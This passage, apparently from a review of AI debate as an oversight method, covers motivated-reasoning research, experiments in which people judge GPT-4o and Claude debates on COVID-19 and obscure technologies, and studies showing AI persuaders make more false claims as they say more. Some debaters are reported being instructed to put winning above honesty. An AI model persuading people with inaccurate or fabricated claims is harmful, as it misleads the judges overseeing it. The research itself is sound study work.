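The evidence for polarisation is weaker. By the end of the 1979 experiment, supporters of capital punishment reported having moved 1.5 points further in favour of it, and opponents 1.7 points further against it. But after seeing only the results, both groups had become more favourable to capital punishment after the study that found a deterrent effect and less favourable after the other. They diverged only after reading the details and criticisms, when each group reported that even the opposing study had strengthened its view. The details included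 tables and graphs, which people may also misread in the direction they favour. If such material lets people explain away a result, a debate provides plenty of it, because each debater's job is to criticise the other's evidence.

But the students were reporting their own change of opinion, and people asked whether a study changed their mind may restate their opinion instead. Later researchers asked for people's opinions before and after they saw the evidence and calculated the difference. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication that measured change this way has found polarisation. Kuhn and Lao (1996), however, conclude in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* that a few people do move from a moderate position to an extreme one after mixed evidence. Others move from neutral to moderate, which can look like polarisation in the averages.

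Guess and Coppock object more to the lack of a control group. Every student in the 1979 experiment read both studies, so nobody knows what they would have reported after reading two on the same side, or none. In Guess and Coppock's own experiment, nearly 700 people read randomly assigned mixtures of favourable, unfavourable and neutral reports on the death penalty. On average, people's belief in deterrence moved towards the evidence they received. Another of their experiments used videos for and against a higher minimum wage. A full dose of favourable argument raised the wage that Democrats wanted by $1.51, and a full dose of unfavourable argument lowered it by $1.38. For Republicans the figures were $0.80 and $1.05. Unwelcome arguments moved people almost as far as welcome ones, and the small differences are within the margin of error.

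These results are strong evidence against backlash (a weight below zero), in which an unwelcome argument strengthens the belief it attacks. They are less informative about mild bias, because a judge with a weight of 0.8 still moves towards the evidence, but not far enough, and detecting the difference would require very precise measurements.

### Harsher scrutiny of opposing arguments

Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, suspected that earlier experiments had missed polarisation because their arguments were too dull to provoke a reaction and because they measured opinion crudely, with a single question. They instead used arguments about gun control and affirmative action from real campaign groups and political parties, and measured opinions with six questions before and after the task. Across two experiments, 262 students each rated four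 arguments for a policy and four against it from 0 to 100. They were told to set their feelings aside and be as objective as possible.

In Taber and Lodge's experiments, students who had strong opinions or knew most about politics rated their own side's arguments as stronger. Students with weak opinions or little political knowledge showed much less of this bias, and often none. A computer secretly timed the reading, and knowledgeable students and those with strong opinions spent four to seven seconds longer (25 to 50 percent) on opposing arguments. When students in the second experiment were asked to list their thoughts, they listed more about opposing arguments, and nearly all of those thoughts were hostile. *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) had already reported that people scrutinized opposing arguments for longer, tried more often to refute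 them and rated them lower.

In another part of the experiments, students could choose which arguments to read. The most knowledgeable students chose arguments from groups that shared their views 70 to 75 percent of the time. A debate judge has to read both sides, but can still read one more critically than the other.

This time the before-and-after measure did show polarisation. After rating arguments about affirmative action, the most knowledgeable third of the students held views 27 percent more extreme than before. Students whose ratings had been lopsided became more extreme on both issues, while those who had rated even-handedly did not, which links the scrutiny to the change of opinion. But every student saw arguments from both sides, so the objection about the missing control group applies here too. The findings on knowledge count against the hope that better-informed judges will be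 fairer, since a well-informed judge has more material to use against an unwelcome argument.

### Belief against quality

Taber and Lodge chose arguments of similar strength, so their results do not show whether a very good argument can overcome a judge's belief. *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025) describes three experiments, published in *Cognition*, in which Deans-Browne and Singmann compared the effects of belief and argument quality. Participants in the United States stated how strongly they believed eight political claims, such as that abortion should be legal, and then rated the quality of one argument about each. The good arguments gave statistics or explained causes, while the bad ones were circular or appealed to authority, popularity or tradition. Participants rated the good arguments higher, but whether an argument agreed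 with their beliefs affected their ratings roughly three times as much. The order of the tasks made no difference, so participants were not favouring their own side merely because they had just been asked about their beliefs.

A ratio such as "three times" depends on which gaps in belief and argument quality are compared. *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority* (Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar experiment with 152 people. On a six-point scale, good arguments scored 1.45 points higher than appeals to authority. Each step on the seven-point belief scale changed the rating by about 0.325 points, so people at opposite ends, six steps apart, would differ by 1.95 points, or about 1.3 times the quality gap. That ratio uses the widest possible gap in belief and one particular gap in quality, and different arguments would have produced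 a different ratio. Two people who are two steps apart would differ by only 0.65 points, so for them quality matters more than belief.

Belief also shifted the ratings of good and bad arguments by about the same amount, so good arguments kept their full advantage even among readers who disagreed with them. The weight w does not quite capture this, because halving the weight of all unwelcome arguments would also halve the difference between strong and weak ones. These readers seem instead to have deducted a fixed amount from the rating of each unwelcome argument. Ratings of quality do not measure how far anyone's credence moved, however.

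Researchers do not yet know how belief produces the effect. One idea is that an agreeable argument reminds readers of other points in its favour, which they then credit to the argument. Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments Cannot Explain Belief-Driven Argument Evaluation* by giving 112 people a surprise memory test on the arguments they had just rated. If the idea were right, people should have mistakenly "remembered" agreeable statements they had never read. This tendency was slight and appeared only for arguments that contradicted themselves. Belief still affected the ratings as usual, by 1.2 points compared with 0.68 for argument quality.

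### Is it irrational?

Someone who doubts that herbal tea cures cancer is right to think less of a study that reports it does. Lord and colleagues used a similar example, and accepted that their students could reasonably rate a study as worse when it contradicted their views. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) describes it as the general consensus that letting prior beliefs affect how one evaluates evidence can be rational, and cites Koehler (1993) among those who hold this view.

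Two judges can give a report its full weight and still rate its source differently, because they started with different beliefs about the claim. Suppose that reliable sources always report the truth about a claim and unreliable ones answer at random. Both judges think a certain source is 78 percent likely to be reliable, but one thinks the claim is 20 percent likely to be true and the other thinks it is 80 percent likely. When the source reports that the claim is true, the report has a strength of about 8, so the first judge moves to 67 percent and the second to 97. By Bayes' rule, the first judge's trust in the source should also fall from 78 to 58 percent, and the second's should rise to 85. If an experimenter asked them to rate the source, their answers would differ in the same way as the students' ratings in 1979.

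The first judge makes a mistake if they then recalculate the strength of the report using the lower trust of 58 percent. The strength drops from 8 to 3.8, the judge ends at 49 percent instead of 67, and the verdict flips. This judge has counted the prior belief twice, once as the starting point and once as a reason to discount the evidence against it. Lord and colleagues saw much the same mistake in the students. They objected to the students' use of their harsh ratings to strengthen the belief that had produced them, not to the ratings themselves.

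Jern and colleagues argue that even polarisation can be rational. In their example, Alice and Bob glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that White is winning. Alice thinks Smith has the white pieces and Bob thinks Jones does, so the same board makes Alice more confident that Smith is the better player and Bob more confident that Jones is. Their beliefs can move in opposite directions because the evidence also depends on something else they disagree about, in this case who is playing White. This could not happen if the evidence depended only on whether the claim was true and they agreed on how it did so.

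For the death penalty, the additional factor might be what the experts believe. Suppose Alice is 80 percent sure that the death penalty deters murder and also 80 percent sure that most experts think it does not. Bob is 80 percent sure of the opposite on both points. Both assume that studies usually reach the right answer when the experts are right, but could reach either answer when the experts are wrong, because researchers tend to find what they expect. Two conflicting studies are therefore evidence that the experts are wrong, which gives Alice more reason to believe in deterrence and Bob less. With the numbers Jern and colleagues chose, Alice's confidence in deterrence rises from 80 to about 88 percent, while Bob's falls from 20 to about 12 percent.

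The example works only because each side believes that the experts disagree with it. Jern and colleagues claim only that the experiment cannot rule out that the students of 1979 thought this way. An explanation this flexible could justify almost any verdict unless someone checks its assumptions.

### Telling doubt from bias

One way to tell bias from reasonable doubt is to ask judges about the evidence before they know which side it favours. An experimenter can describe how a study will work and ask how likely it is to find deterrence if deterrence is real, and how likely if it is not. The two answers give the judge's likelihood ratio. If the judge then sees the result and changes their belief by less than this ratio requires, mistrust of the method can't explain the difference, because the judge's answers already allowed for it. In the 1979 experiment, the students saw each result before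 they rated the study. Taber and Lodge, and Deans-Browne and Singmann, also collected their ratings from people who could see which side an argument was on. The ratings are therefore compatible with reasonable doubt as well as with bias.

Another check is to hold the evidence fixed and change only the conclusion. Deans-Browne and Singmann came close to this in their third experiment, as Hedrih reports. For each topic they wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning argument from essentially the same sentences, some supporting the conclusion and some opposing it, in a different order. Left-leaning participants preferred the version with the left-leaning conclusion, and right-leaning participants preferred the other. Doubts about a source are a poor explanation for this, since both versions contained the same information. But each group may have found some of the sentences more believable than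 others, and so thought that the mixture favoured its own side. *How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation* (Yousefi, Deans-Browne and colleagues, 2026) also found that British adults rated identical arguments about immigration differently depending on their attitudes. That difference alone does not show bias, because people with different background knowledge can reasonably disagree about the same text.

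The extra time that Taber and Lodge recorded is harder to defend. It makes sense to check a surprising argument more carefully, but the judge then has to allow for having checked only one side. Suppose each side makes ten arguments, and three on each side contain a hidden flaw. A judge who examines only the opposing arguments will find three flaws there, miss the three on the favored side, and count ten good arguments against seven. The flaws found are real, and the judge may feel fair, but the correct count is seven against seven. Taber and Lodge grant that a carefully formed opinion may deserve more trust than a campaign group's latest argument, and that "skepticism" could replace "bias" throughout their article. But they also hold that someone who distorts all new information to fit an old opinion is no longer responding to the world.

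Experimenters can avoid the influence of background knowledge by giving people their prior beliefs. Jern and colleagues told 417 people about a patient with one of four invented diseases, which belonged to two classes. A chart showed how common each disease was, and two test results then pointed to different classes. In one group, the tests named the most common disease of the likelier class and the rarest disease of the other. The result naming the rare disease was probably a mistake, so an ideal reasoner would become more confident in the likelier class. In another group, the tests named diseases that would make an ideal reasoner less confident in that class. A control group received results that should have left people's confidence unchanged.

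When the experimenters pointed out that both tests could not be right, 43 percent of the first group became more confident, compared with 22 percent of the control group. In the group that should have lost confidence, 63 percent did, compared with 39 percent of the control group. Many people in every group gave the wrong response, but reactions generally depended on whether the prior belief justified discounting a result. People who always explain away unwelcome evidence would have become more confident in all three groups.

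Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues (2025), in *Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization*, repeated the experiment with 314 people and also measured how much their confidence changed. Beliefs moved in similar directions to those in the original experiment. But in the group that should have polarised, the average change in confidence was hardly different from that in the control group, so people polarised less than an ideal reasoner would have. The model that fit best assumed that people can keep only two possible explanations in mind at a time. Both experiments show that people can discount evidence for good reasons when they have nothing at stake, as when judging which disease an imaginary patient has. This may not apply to the students who picked apart arguments about gun control, because they cared a good deal about the issue.

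## What happened when people judged debates on contested facts

The experiments on capital punishment and gun control tracked changes in people's opinions, which could not be marked right or wrong. Rahman et al. and Carro et al. used factual claims with known answers and recruited judges with prior beliefs on both sides. Their studies provide the most direct evidence on whether a debate between AI systems brings such judges closer to the truth. In both studies, judges were right more often after a debate than before, but the gains are less certain than they look.

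### Debates about COVID-19

Rahman and colleagues first surveyed 650 people in the United States about the pandemic. They classed people as sceptical if they believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective, and as mainstream if they held the prevailing scientific views. After removing people who answered carelessly or inconsistently, they kept 34 judges of each kind.

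The judges decided whether claims about COVID-19 were true. One claim was that hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, consistently helps patients in hospital. Others were that infected people without symptoms may carry as much virus as people with symptoms, and that men often have more antibodies than women after exposure. A language model matched the claims to the survey questions, so each judge received claims on subjects they had already been asked about.

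Each judge first answered "true" or "false" and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Three rounds of argument followed. In a debate, two copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, made opening arguments, rebutted each other and then made closing arguments. In consultancy, a single copy argued for its assigned answer, and the judge had to write a response of at least 50 characters after each round. After the last round, the judge answered the question again and explained the decision. A session took about 11 minutes.

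The AI systems could cite web pages, and the researchers had collected both reliable and unreliable pages so that the false side would have something to cite. The adviser's instructions put winning above absolute honesty. Judges had no access to the sources and, unlike judges in the reading-comprehension experiments, saw no quotations marked as genuine. They could see that the two sides cited different studies, but had no easy way to find out which to believe.

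The first version of the study reported human verdicts on COVID-19 claims only, from 448 sessions in each format. Under debate, accuracy rose from 63.2 percent (283 correct verdicts) to 70.1 percent (314), so helpful reversals outnumbered harmful ones by 31. Under consultancy, it fell from 61.4 percent (275) to 60.0 percent (269), with six more harmful reversals than helpful ones.

The later version, for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, adds climate claims and reports that debate led consultancy by 4 to 10 percentage points. The lead on COVID-19 claims was 10 points, so the lead on climate claims was presumably about 4.

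If all the sessions were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the 10-point lead would run from about 4 to 16 points. The true interval is somewhat wider because each judge gave several verdicts. Some of the lead may be due to the way debate judges were selected from among the consultancy judges. But the two formats started within two points of each other, so the debate judges were hardly better informed.

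Debate may have done better partly because opponents criticise each other. Two language models labelled the persuasion strategies in the transcripts, and both detected conflicting evidence in 67 percent of debates but only 43 to 56 percent of consultancies. They found accusations of inconsistency or fallacy in 7 to 8 percent of debates and at most 3 percent of consultancies. Emotional appeals were rare in both formats, but this is weak evidence about what a determined liar would do, because the instructions steered the systems towards citing sources.

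### Mainstream and sceptical judges

Debate's lead over consultancy was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 points for sceptical ones. Readers of the study's abstract could easily mistake these figures for how much each group improved between its first and second answers.

It's tempting to conclude that debate works best for people who already hold accurate beliefs. But the difference between the groups came mostly from consultancy. Combining the two leads with the overall scores and the odds ratios that Rahman and colleagues report gives approximate accuracies for each group:

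| | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream judges | 56 percent | 71 percent |
| Sceptical judges | 64 percent | 69 percent |

The groups did about equally well after debates, but mainstream judges did worse with a single adviser, so debate helped them more. Rahman and colleagues suggest that it helped by exposing them to competing evidence. Alternatively, people who generally trust scientific sources may be easier to mislead with a citation, while sceptics may doubt any adviser, honest or not.

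The difference between the groups could be due to chance, in which case neither explanation is needed. An odds ratio compares the odds of a right verdict in two groups, and a ratio of 1 means no difference. The ratio for mainstream against sceptical judges was 0.70 under consultancy (95 percent confidence interval 0.42 to 1.10) and 1.10 under debate (0.71 to 1.71). The ratio of the second figure to the first, which measures whether debate helped one group more than the other, was 1.55 (0.87 to 2.74). All three intervals include 1, so the experiment does not establish whether debate helps mainstream judges more. It also provides no evidence that debate drove the two groups further apart.

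The groups also had similar accuracy before the debates. One began with the right answer in 64.2 percent of its sessions, which implies about 62 percent for the other. This is odd if the experiment was testing judges whose beliefs misled them, because the sceptics should then have been much less accurate at the start.

One likely reason is that many of the claims had little to do with the beliefs used to sort the judges. Someone who thinks that the virus came from a laboratory and that vaccines don't work may have no opinion on whether men produce more antibodies than women. The hydroxychloroquine claim is different, because sceptics had often heard the drug praised and mainstream judges had often heard it dismissed. The two groups' beliefs may also have led them to err on different claims, so that their errors balanced out. An experimenter could check this by scoring claims whose true answer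 fits a judge's beliefs separately from claims whose true answer conflicts with them. A biased judge would do much better on the first kind, and a debate that reduces the bias would narrow that gap.

### Confidence after the debates

Debate judges' Brier score improved from 0.272 to 0.231, while consultancy judges' score worsened from 0.266 to 0.335. Always answering 50 percent gives a score of 0.25, so debate seems to have taken judges from worse than that baseline to slightly better, and consultancy seems to have made them much worse.

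The confidence scale makes that comparison doubtful, because the calibration plots treat a stated confidence of 80 as an 80 percent chance of being right. A judge who is guessing might choose "true" and set the slider to 10. If the claim is true, that judge scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81, which is very poor for someone who honestly reported being unsure. If 0 on the slider meant a coin toss and 100 meant certainty, a confidence of 10 would become a probability of 55 percent and the score would be only 0.20.

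The benchmark of 0.25 is therefore too strict for people who used the low end of the scale to mean "I don't know". It is safer to compare each group with its own earlier score, since the same people used the same scale both times. Guessing also can't explain all of the decline under consultancy, because Rahman and colleagues found that judges who reported high confidence were markedly overconfident.

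Brier scores also improve when people are simply right more often. To allow for this, we can imagine a judge who knows only the group's overall accuracy and states it as the confidence every time. The last column gives that judge's score:

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Score for always stating the group's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before debate | 63.2 percent | 0.272 | 0.233 |
| After debate | 70.1 percent | 0.231 | 0.210 |
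| Before consultancy | 61.4 percent | 0.266 | 0.237 |
| After consultancy | 60.0 percent | 0.335 | 0.240 |

More than half of the improvement under debate came from better accuracy, and the rest from confidence that fitted the verdicts better. But even after debates, the judges scored slightly worse than someone who said "70 percent" every time, and their confidence in a verdict was a poor guide to whether it was right. Under consultancy, accuracy barely changed, so nearly all of the drop in scores came from confidence that fitted the verdicts less well. After three rounds with a fluent adviser, judges were too sure of themselves at the upper end of the confidence scale.

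### Ten little-known technologies

Carro and colleagues chose topics that most people understand only vaguely. One was mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things. For each of ten topics, the team wrote a true and a false general belief and ten pairs of more specific statements.

The false general belief about supersonic aircraft is that they have never existed. A judge who holds this belief then chooses between two statements about American policy in the 1970s. The true statement is that the policy restricted an existing market, and the false one is that it concerned exploratory research. The general belief makes the false statement more attractive but doesn't settle which statement is true.

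The two debaters wrote their arguments simultaneously, in three turns of at most 100 words. They had no information about the judge's beliefs and, unlike the debaters in the reading-comprehension experiments, no special access to the answers. Their only advantage was that Claude Opus 4.5 has more knowledge of such topics than most people.

Each debater had to argue consistently with a general belief as well as with the specific statement, and this rule may have affected the results a good deal. Without it, two models trained to be truthful might have drifted towards the same position in different words. But the rule also prevented the debater on the false side from choosing its most convincing lie. For example, it could not admit that Concorde flew and then mislead the judge about a detail of American policy. It had to claim that no such aircraft existed, which a judge who vaguely remembered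 Concorde might reject at once.

The rise in accuracy under debate, from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, was statistically significant (p = 0.028), while the slight fall under consultancy, from 51.25 to 48.75 percent, was not. The debate percentages correspond to 38 and then 53 correct answers from 92 judges, and the consultancy percentages to 41 and then 39 from 80. With 92 judges, the 95 percent confidence interval around 57.6 percent runs from about 47 to 67 percent. The debate judges therefore did better than they had at first, but their final verdicts were not reliably better than guessing.

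The low starting point is probably partly due to bad luck in who joined the group. About half of the judges started from each general belief, so one would expect about half of their first answers to be right. If all 92 had ignored the debate and guessed again at random, their accuracy would have risen by nearly nine points on average.

Comparison with the consultancy group doesn't rule this out, because that group started at 51 percent and had no unluckily low score to recover from. Final accuracy was 8.9 points higher with debate, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −6 to 24. The difference between the two groups' changes in accuracy is larger, at 18.8 points, but it includes the ten-point difference at the start. A significant rise in one group but not the other doesn't establish that the groups differ. The result is compatible with debate having a useful advantage or almost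 none.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether a corrected belief carries over to other questions. Another group read a debate on one statement and then answered a different question about the same topic. For example, after the debate on 1970s policy, they might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Someone who learned from the debate that supersonic airliners existed should find the commercial flight more plausible, even though neither debater mentioned the accident.

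Accuracy in this test rose from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, which matches 45 and then 52 right answers from 89 judges. The team describes this as a benefit that transfers, but the change was not statistically significant. The reported p-value is 1.0. A net gain of seven judges could not produce that value in a single test, so the team presumably corrected for the number of tests it ran. The result does not prove that nothing transferred, because with so few judges the true effect could be anything from a slight loss to a gain as large as in the main experiment.

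The final accuracy is almost the same as that of the judges who answered the question under debate, and this is mildly encouraging. Taken together, the two groups gave 105 right answers out of 181, or 58 percent, with an interval from about 51 to 65. So people who had read one of these debates probably did do a little better than chance. They also did better when they were sure, since highly confident verdicts after a debate were more reliable than hesitant ones. (Accuracy was higher again, at 65.3 percent, when the team combined several judges' verdicts by weighted voting.)

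### Why some debates helped more than others

In the reading-comprehension experiment by Khan and colleagues, people were 28 points more accurate after a debate than without help. The gain was 7 points on COVID-19 claims and 16 points on little-known technologies, though perhaps half of that 16-point gain reflects people's low initial accuracy.

The most important difference is probably in what the judges lacked. Judges of debates about a story lacked only the text, which the debaters could quote, while judges of COVID-19 claims lacked both the journal articles and the training to tell a strong study from a weak one. More citations don't solve that problem when the other side has citations too. In the technology debates, judges had only the debaters' words and any general knowledge that made one account sound more plausible.

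The same debate can also reverse far more verdicts among people with a vague impression than among people with a conviction, even if both groups give it full weight. Carro and colleagues chose topics that produce vague impressions, so their debates look more effective than they would on a topic like vaccines.

Neither experiment shows how debate works on people who feel strongly about the exact claim in dispute. The technology judges had little reason to care about the answer. The COVID-19 judges held firm views about the pandemic, but they often judged details that those views did not cover. Having vaccine sceptics judge debates on whether vaccines prevent deaths would be a much harder test.

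The choice of claims also affects what judges must do to reach the right verdict. In the technology experiment, they chose between two contradictory statements, so they could pick whichever seemed closer to the truth. In the COVID-19 experiment, they had to call a single sentence true or false, so a debater could exploit a vague word such as "consistently" or "often".

In *To debate or not debate*, Morin studied whether scientists do more harm than good by debating sceptics. He had 208 people read part of a debate between a scientist and a sceptic, varying the issue and the sceptic's position and title. Reading the debate could influence people, but the effects depended on the issue. This is a good reason not to generalise from results on COVID-19 to all contested facts, especially since debate's lead over consultancy seems to shrink from 10 points to about 4 on climate claims.

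Some of the difference may come from the judges' effort. Two of the researchers in the earlier experiment with human debaters judged 36 of its debates between them and got every one right, while accuracy across all its judges was 84 percent. They knew the format far better than an ordinary participant could, so their results don't show how well the public would do. But the results suggest that more care could have prevented many of the wrong verdicts in those debates. Nobody has shown the same for COVID-19 claims, where even a careful judge can run out of things to check.

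### AI judges as stand-ins for biased people

Recruiting people with particular beliefs is slow and expensive, so both teams also gave such beliefs to AI judges. Rahman and colleagues told GPT-4o to judge as a real survey participant would, and gave it that person's age, sex, education, politics, religion and answers about COVID-19.

These AI judges were right after 77.3 percent of debates, and after 78.5 percent when the debaters also knew whom the judge was imitating. People were right 70.1 percent of the time, and GPT-4o was right 69.8 percent of the time when it wasn't imitating anyone. Rahman and colleagues take this as a sign that AI judges with human-like identities could help to supervise advanced models. But the AI judges imitated people poorly, because they were right more often and so failed to reproduce many of the human mistakes that a study of bias needs.

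The rates of agreement point the same way. After debates, AI judges with a borrowed identity gave the same verdict as the human judge 66.1 percent of the time, compared with 67.9 percent for AI judges without one. Both figures are well above 50 percent, but two accurate judges will often agree merely because both are right. If one judge is right 70.1 percent of the time, the other is right 78.5 percent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree in about 61 percent of cases:

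0.701 × 0.785 + 0.299 × 0.215 = 0.61

The AI judges' agreement with people was only about five percentage points higher than that. Giving the AI judges a persona helped more in consultancy, where it raised agreement from 52.2 to 64.7 percent. An experimenter might use AI judges to test a consultancy design before paying for human judges, but the AI judges' verdicts on debates predict people's votes poorly.

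Carro and colleagues found that debate gave AI judges no gain comparable to that of human judges in most settings, and sometimes lowered their accuracy. Even without an assigned belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8 to 90.4 percent while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, although the fall was not quite statistically significant. Both models could answer most of the questions correctly before the debate began, so they had less to gain from a good argument, and more to lose from a bad one, than a non-expert who starts near 50 percent.

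The two studies' findings can both be true because they compared debate with different things. Rahman and colleagues found that debate helped every kind of AI judge they tried, but they were comparing it with consultancy. Carro and colleagues compared verdicts after a debate with verdicts before it. For example, an AI judge might be right 80 percent of the time alone, 75 percent after a debate and 60 percent after consultancy. Debate would then be 15 points better than consultancy but 5 points worse than leaving the judge alone.

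Something like this may have happened with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model and one of the AI judges in the COVID-19 study. It was right 70.7 percent of the time after debates and about 52 percent after consultancy, which is close to what a judge would score by believing every adviser. In further tests that included climate claims, the same model only sometimes did better with a debate than when it answered unaided. About four-fifths of those climate claims were true, so an AI judge could have scored close to 80 percent by answering "true" every time.

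## How order, length, confidence and trust in the speaker sway a judge

A judge with no opinion on the subject can still lean towards whoever speaks last, makes more claims, sounds surer or has the better reputation. Some of these cues are informative, so it is often hard to tell when following them is a bias.

### Speaking order

For a judge who follows Bayes' rule, order makes no difference: equally strong opposing arguments cancel out, whichever comes first. Hogarth and Einhorn described people differently in *Order effects in belief updating* (1992). In their belief-adjustment model, a person holds a current belief S, between 0 and 1, and adjusts it after each piece of evidence:

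after an argument for the claim: new S = S + β(1 − S)s

after an argument against the claim: new S = S − αSs

Here s is the strength of the argument, from 0 to 1, and α and β are the person's sensitivity to unfavourable and favourable evidence. A belief changes more when it has more room to move, so a strong belief loses more to unfavourable evidence than it gains from favourable evidence. Ibrahim and Shehata describe this as a contrast or surprise effect in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*.

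Suppose a judge's belief starts at 0.5, both sensitivities are 1, and each side has one argument of strength 0.6. If the favourable argument comes first, the belief rises to 0.8 and then drops by 0.8 × 0.6 to 0.32. If that argument comes second, the belief falls to 0.2 and then rises by 0.8 × 0.6 to 0.68. The side that speaks last wins in both cases, even though the arguments are the same.

The size of the order effect depends on p, the pull of the favourable argument (βs), and n, the pull of the unfavourable one (αs). Whatever the starting belief, the judge ends up exactly p × n higher when the favourable argument comes last than when it comes first. In the example, that is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The gap therefore grows as the opposing arguments get stronger. Two arguments on the same side produce no gap, a prediction that *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) applies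 to auditors working through a client's evidence. Extra rounds don't reduce the gap. If the speakers in the example alternate for three rounds with arguments of the same strength, the judge ends at 0.29 or 0.71, depending on who speaks last.

*Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports experiments in which people gave the latest evidence too much weight when the items conflicted. The effect was larger when the items were further apart, and it persisted even after training meant to help people understand the task.

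The model also allows for a first-speaker advantage. When people hear a few simple items and give their opinion only at the end, Hogarth and Einhorn expect them to start from the first item and make a single adjustment for all the rest, which is usually too small. With complex material, people update as they go, even unprompted, so the latest item again has the most influence. In a long series, people pay less attention as it goes on, and later items lose some of their influence. A debate of a few dense speeches is short and complex, so the model predicts an advantage for the last speaker.

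A simpler account uses the odds model of a judge, with a weight on the old belief as well as on the new evidence. *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating* shows that a judge who gives too little weight to the earlier belief will favour recent evidence. Discounting all new evidence equally does not have this effect. For instance, a judge might halve the logarithm of the old odds before adding each new argument. After hearing one argument of strength 8 on each side, that judge ends at 26 percent if the favourable argument came first and 74 percent if it came last.

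*Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias* notes that some experiments find the first of two persuasive opinions more influential and others the last, and that researchers often link the first pattern to confirmation bias. On that view, the judge forms a belief from the first speech and then protects it. Early commitment may have a similar effect. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes a study in which students playing jurors gave a tentative verdict, which then influenced their final one. Asking judges for a probability after every speech may therefore change the result, either by encouraging step-by-step updating or by committing them to a view early.

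*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) measured the last speaker's advantage in actual debates with an AI judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Four language models debated 145 subjective questions, mostly moral dilemmas such as whether a teacher should ignore a student's cheating. When the debaters took turns, each pair of models met 290 times and swapped who opened, so a judge unaffected by speaking order would have given the second speaker about 145 wins. The second speaker won far more often than that in every pairing but one.

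The exception was GPT-o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash, where GPT-o3 won 76 percent of the debates. A large gap in skill can hide the effect of order, because a debater that wins nearly every time wins from either position.

Part of the second speaker's advantage may be deserved, because the judge may have heard better arguments from that side. The second speaker has read the opponent's latest speech and so gets one more chance to attack, and nobody can answer the final speech. The questions had no right answers, so the experiment can't show whether the advantage made verdicts worse. Order was also far from decisive, since the judge chose the same side about 86 percent of the time on average across repeated debates on the same question.

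There is less direct evidence about human judges. In the reading-comprehension experiments by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues, both debaters wrote each speech without seeing the other's, so neither had the extra chance to attack that comes with speaking last. Randomising which speech appears first cancels any remaining order effect on average.

Averaging results across both speaking orders helps an experimenter more than a judge, because it removes order bias from the overall results but not from individual verdicts. If the last speaker always wins and each side speaks last half the time, each side will win half the debates, even though order decided every verdict. A judge with one important question to settle would need to read the debate in both orders, or share the work with another judge who reads it in the opposite order.

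### Length and the number of claims

A speaker who says more gives the listener more reasons to agree, and language models can produce a lot of text very quickly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of people, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. Listeners in Britain rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a person or an AI system without being told which, and then rated their agreement again.

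The debaters had chosen the policies themselves and done about eight hours of paid research. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI systems' replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second.

To test whether length and speed mattered, the researchers held the AI systems to roughly the debaters' levels of both. They also let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI system and see what it would have written in their place. These coached debaters still trailed the unrestricted systems by 4.1 points, but they tied with the restricted ones (difference 0.0, 95 percent confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). This is good evidence that the advantage came from producing more text faster. Because the restriction changed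 length and speed together, the result doesn't show which mattered more.

Hackenburg and colleagues think persuasiveness depends on the number of checkable claims, which fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12 when the AI systems were restricted. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness. But the coached debaters fit this explanation poorly. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, an increase of 54 percent, which implies a total of four or five. The debaters did as well as restricted AI systems that made more than twice as many claims, so something besides the number of claims must have made them persuasive.

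Listeners can have good reason to be swayed by many claims. Each claim may add evidence, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one consideration that matters to a particular listener. Being swayed this way becomes a bias when the listener treats the length of the list as a sign of quality, and the evidence on accuracy suggests that something like this happened. False claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones, and the share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether listeners thought their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

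An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*), tested language models on nearly 77,000 people and compared eight ways of instructing a model to persuade. An instruction to supply facts and evidence worked best. It moved opinion by 10.6 points, 27 percent more than the 8.3 points for a plain instruction to be persuasive.

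When one version of GPT-4o was told to use information, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 otherwise, but the share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 percent. Listeners therefore heard roughly twice as many true claims and at least four times as many false ones. For GPT-4.5, the accurate share fell from 70 to 56 percent in one experiment and from 82 to 72 percent in another.

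The false claims seem to be a by-product of trying to say more. When the researchers told another model to use fabricated information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. Lying itself therefore gains a speaker little. But a listener who can't tell false claims from true ones will give both the same credit.

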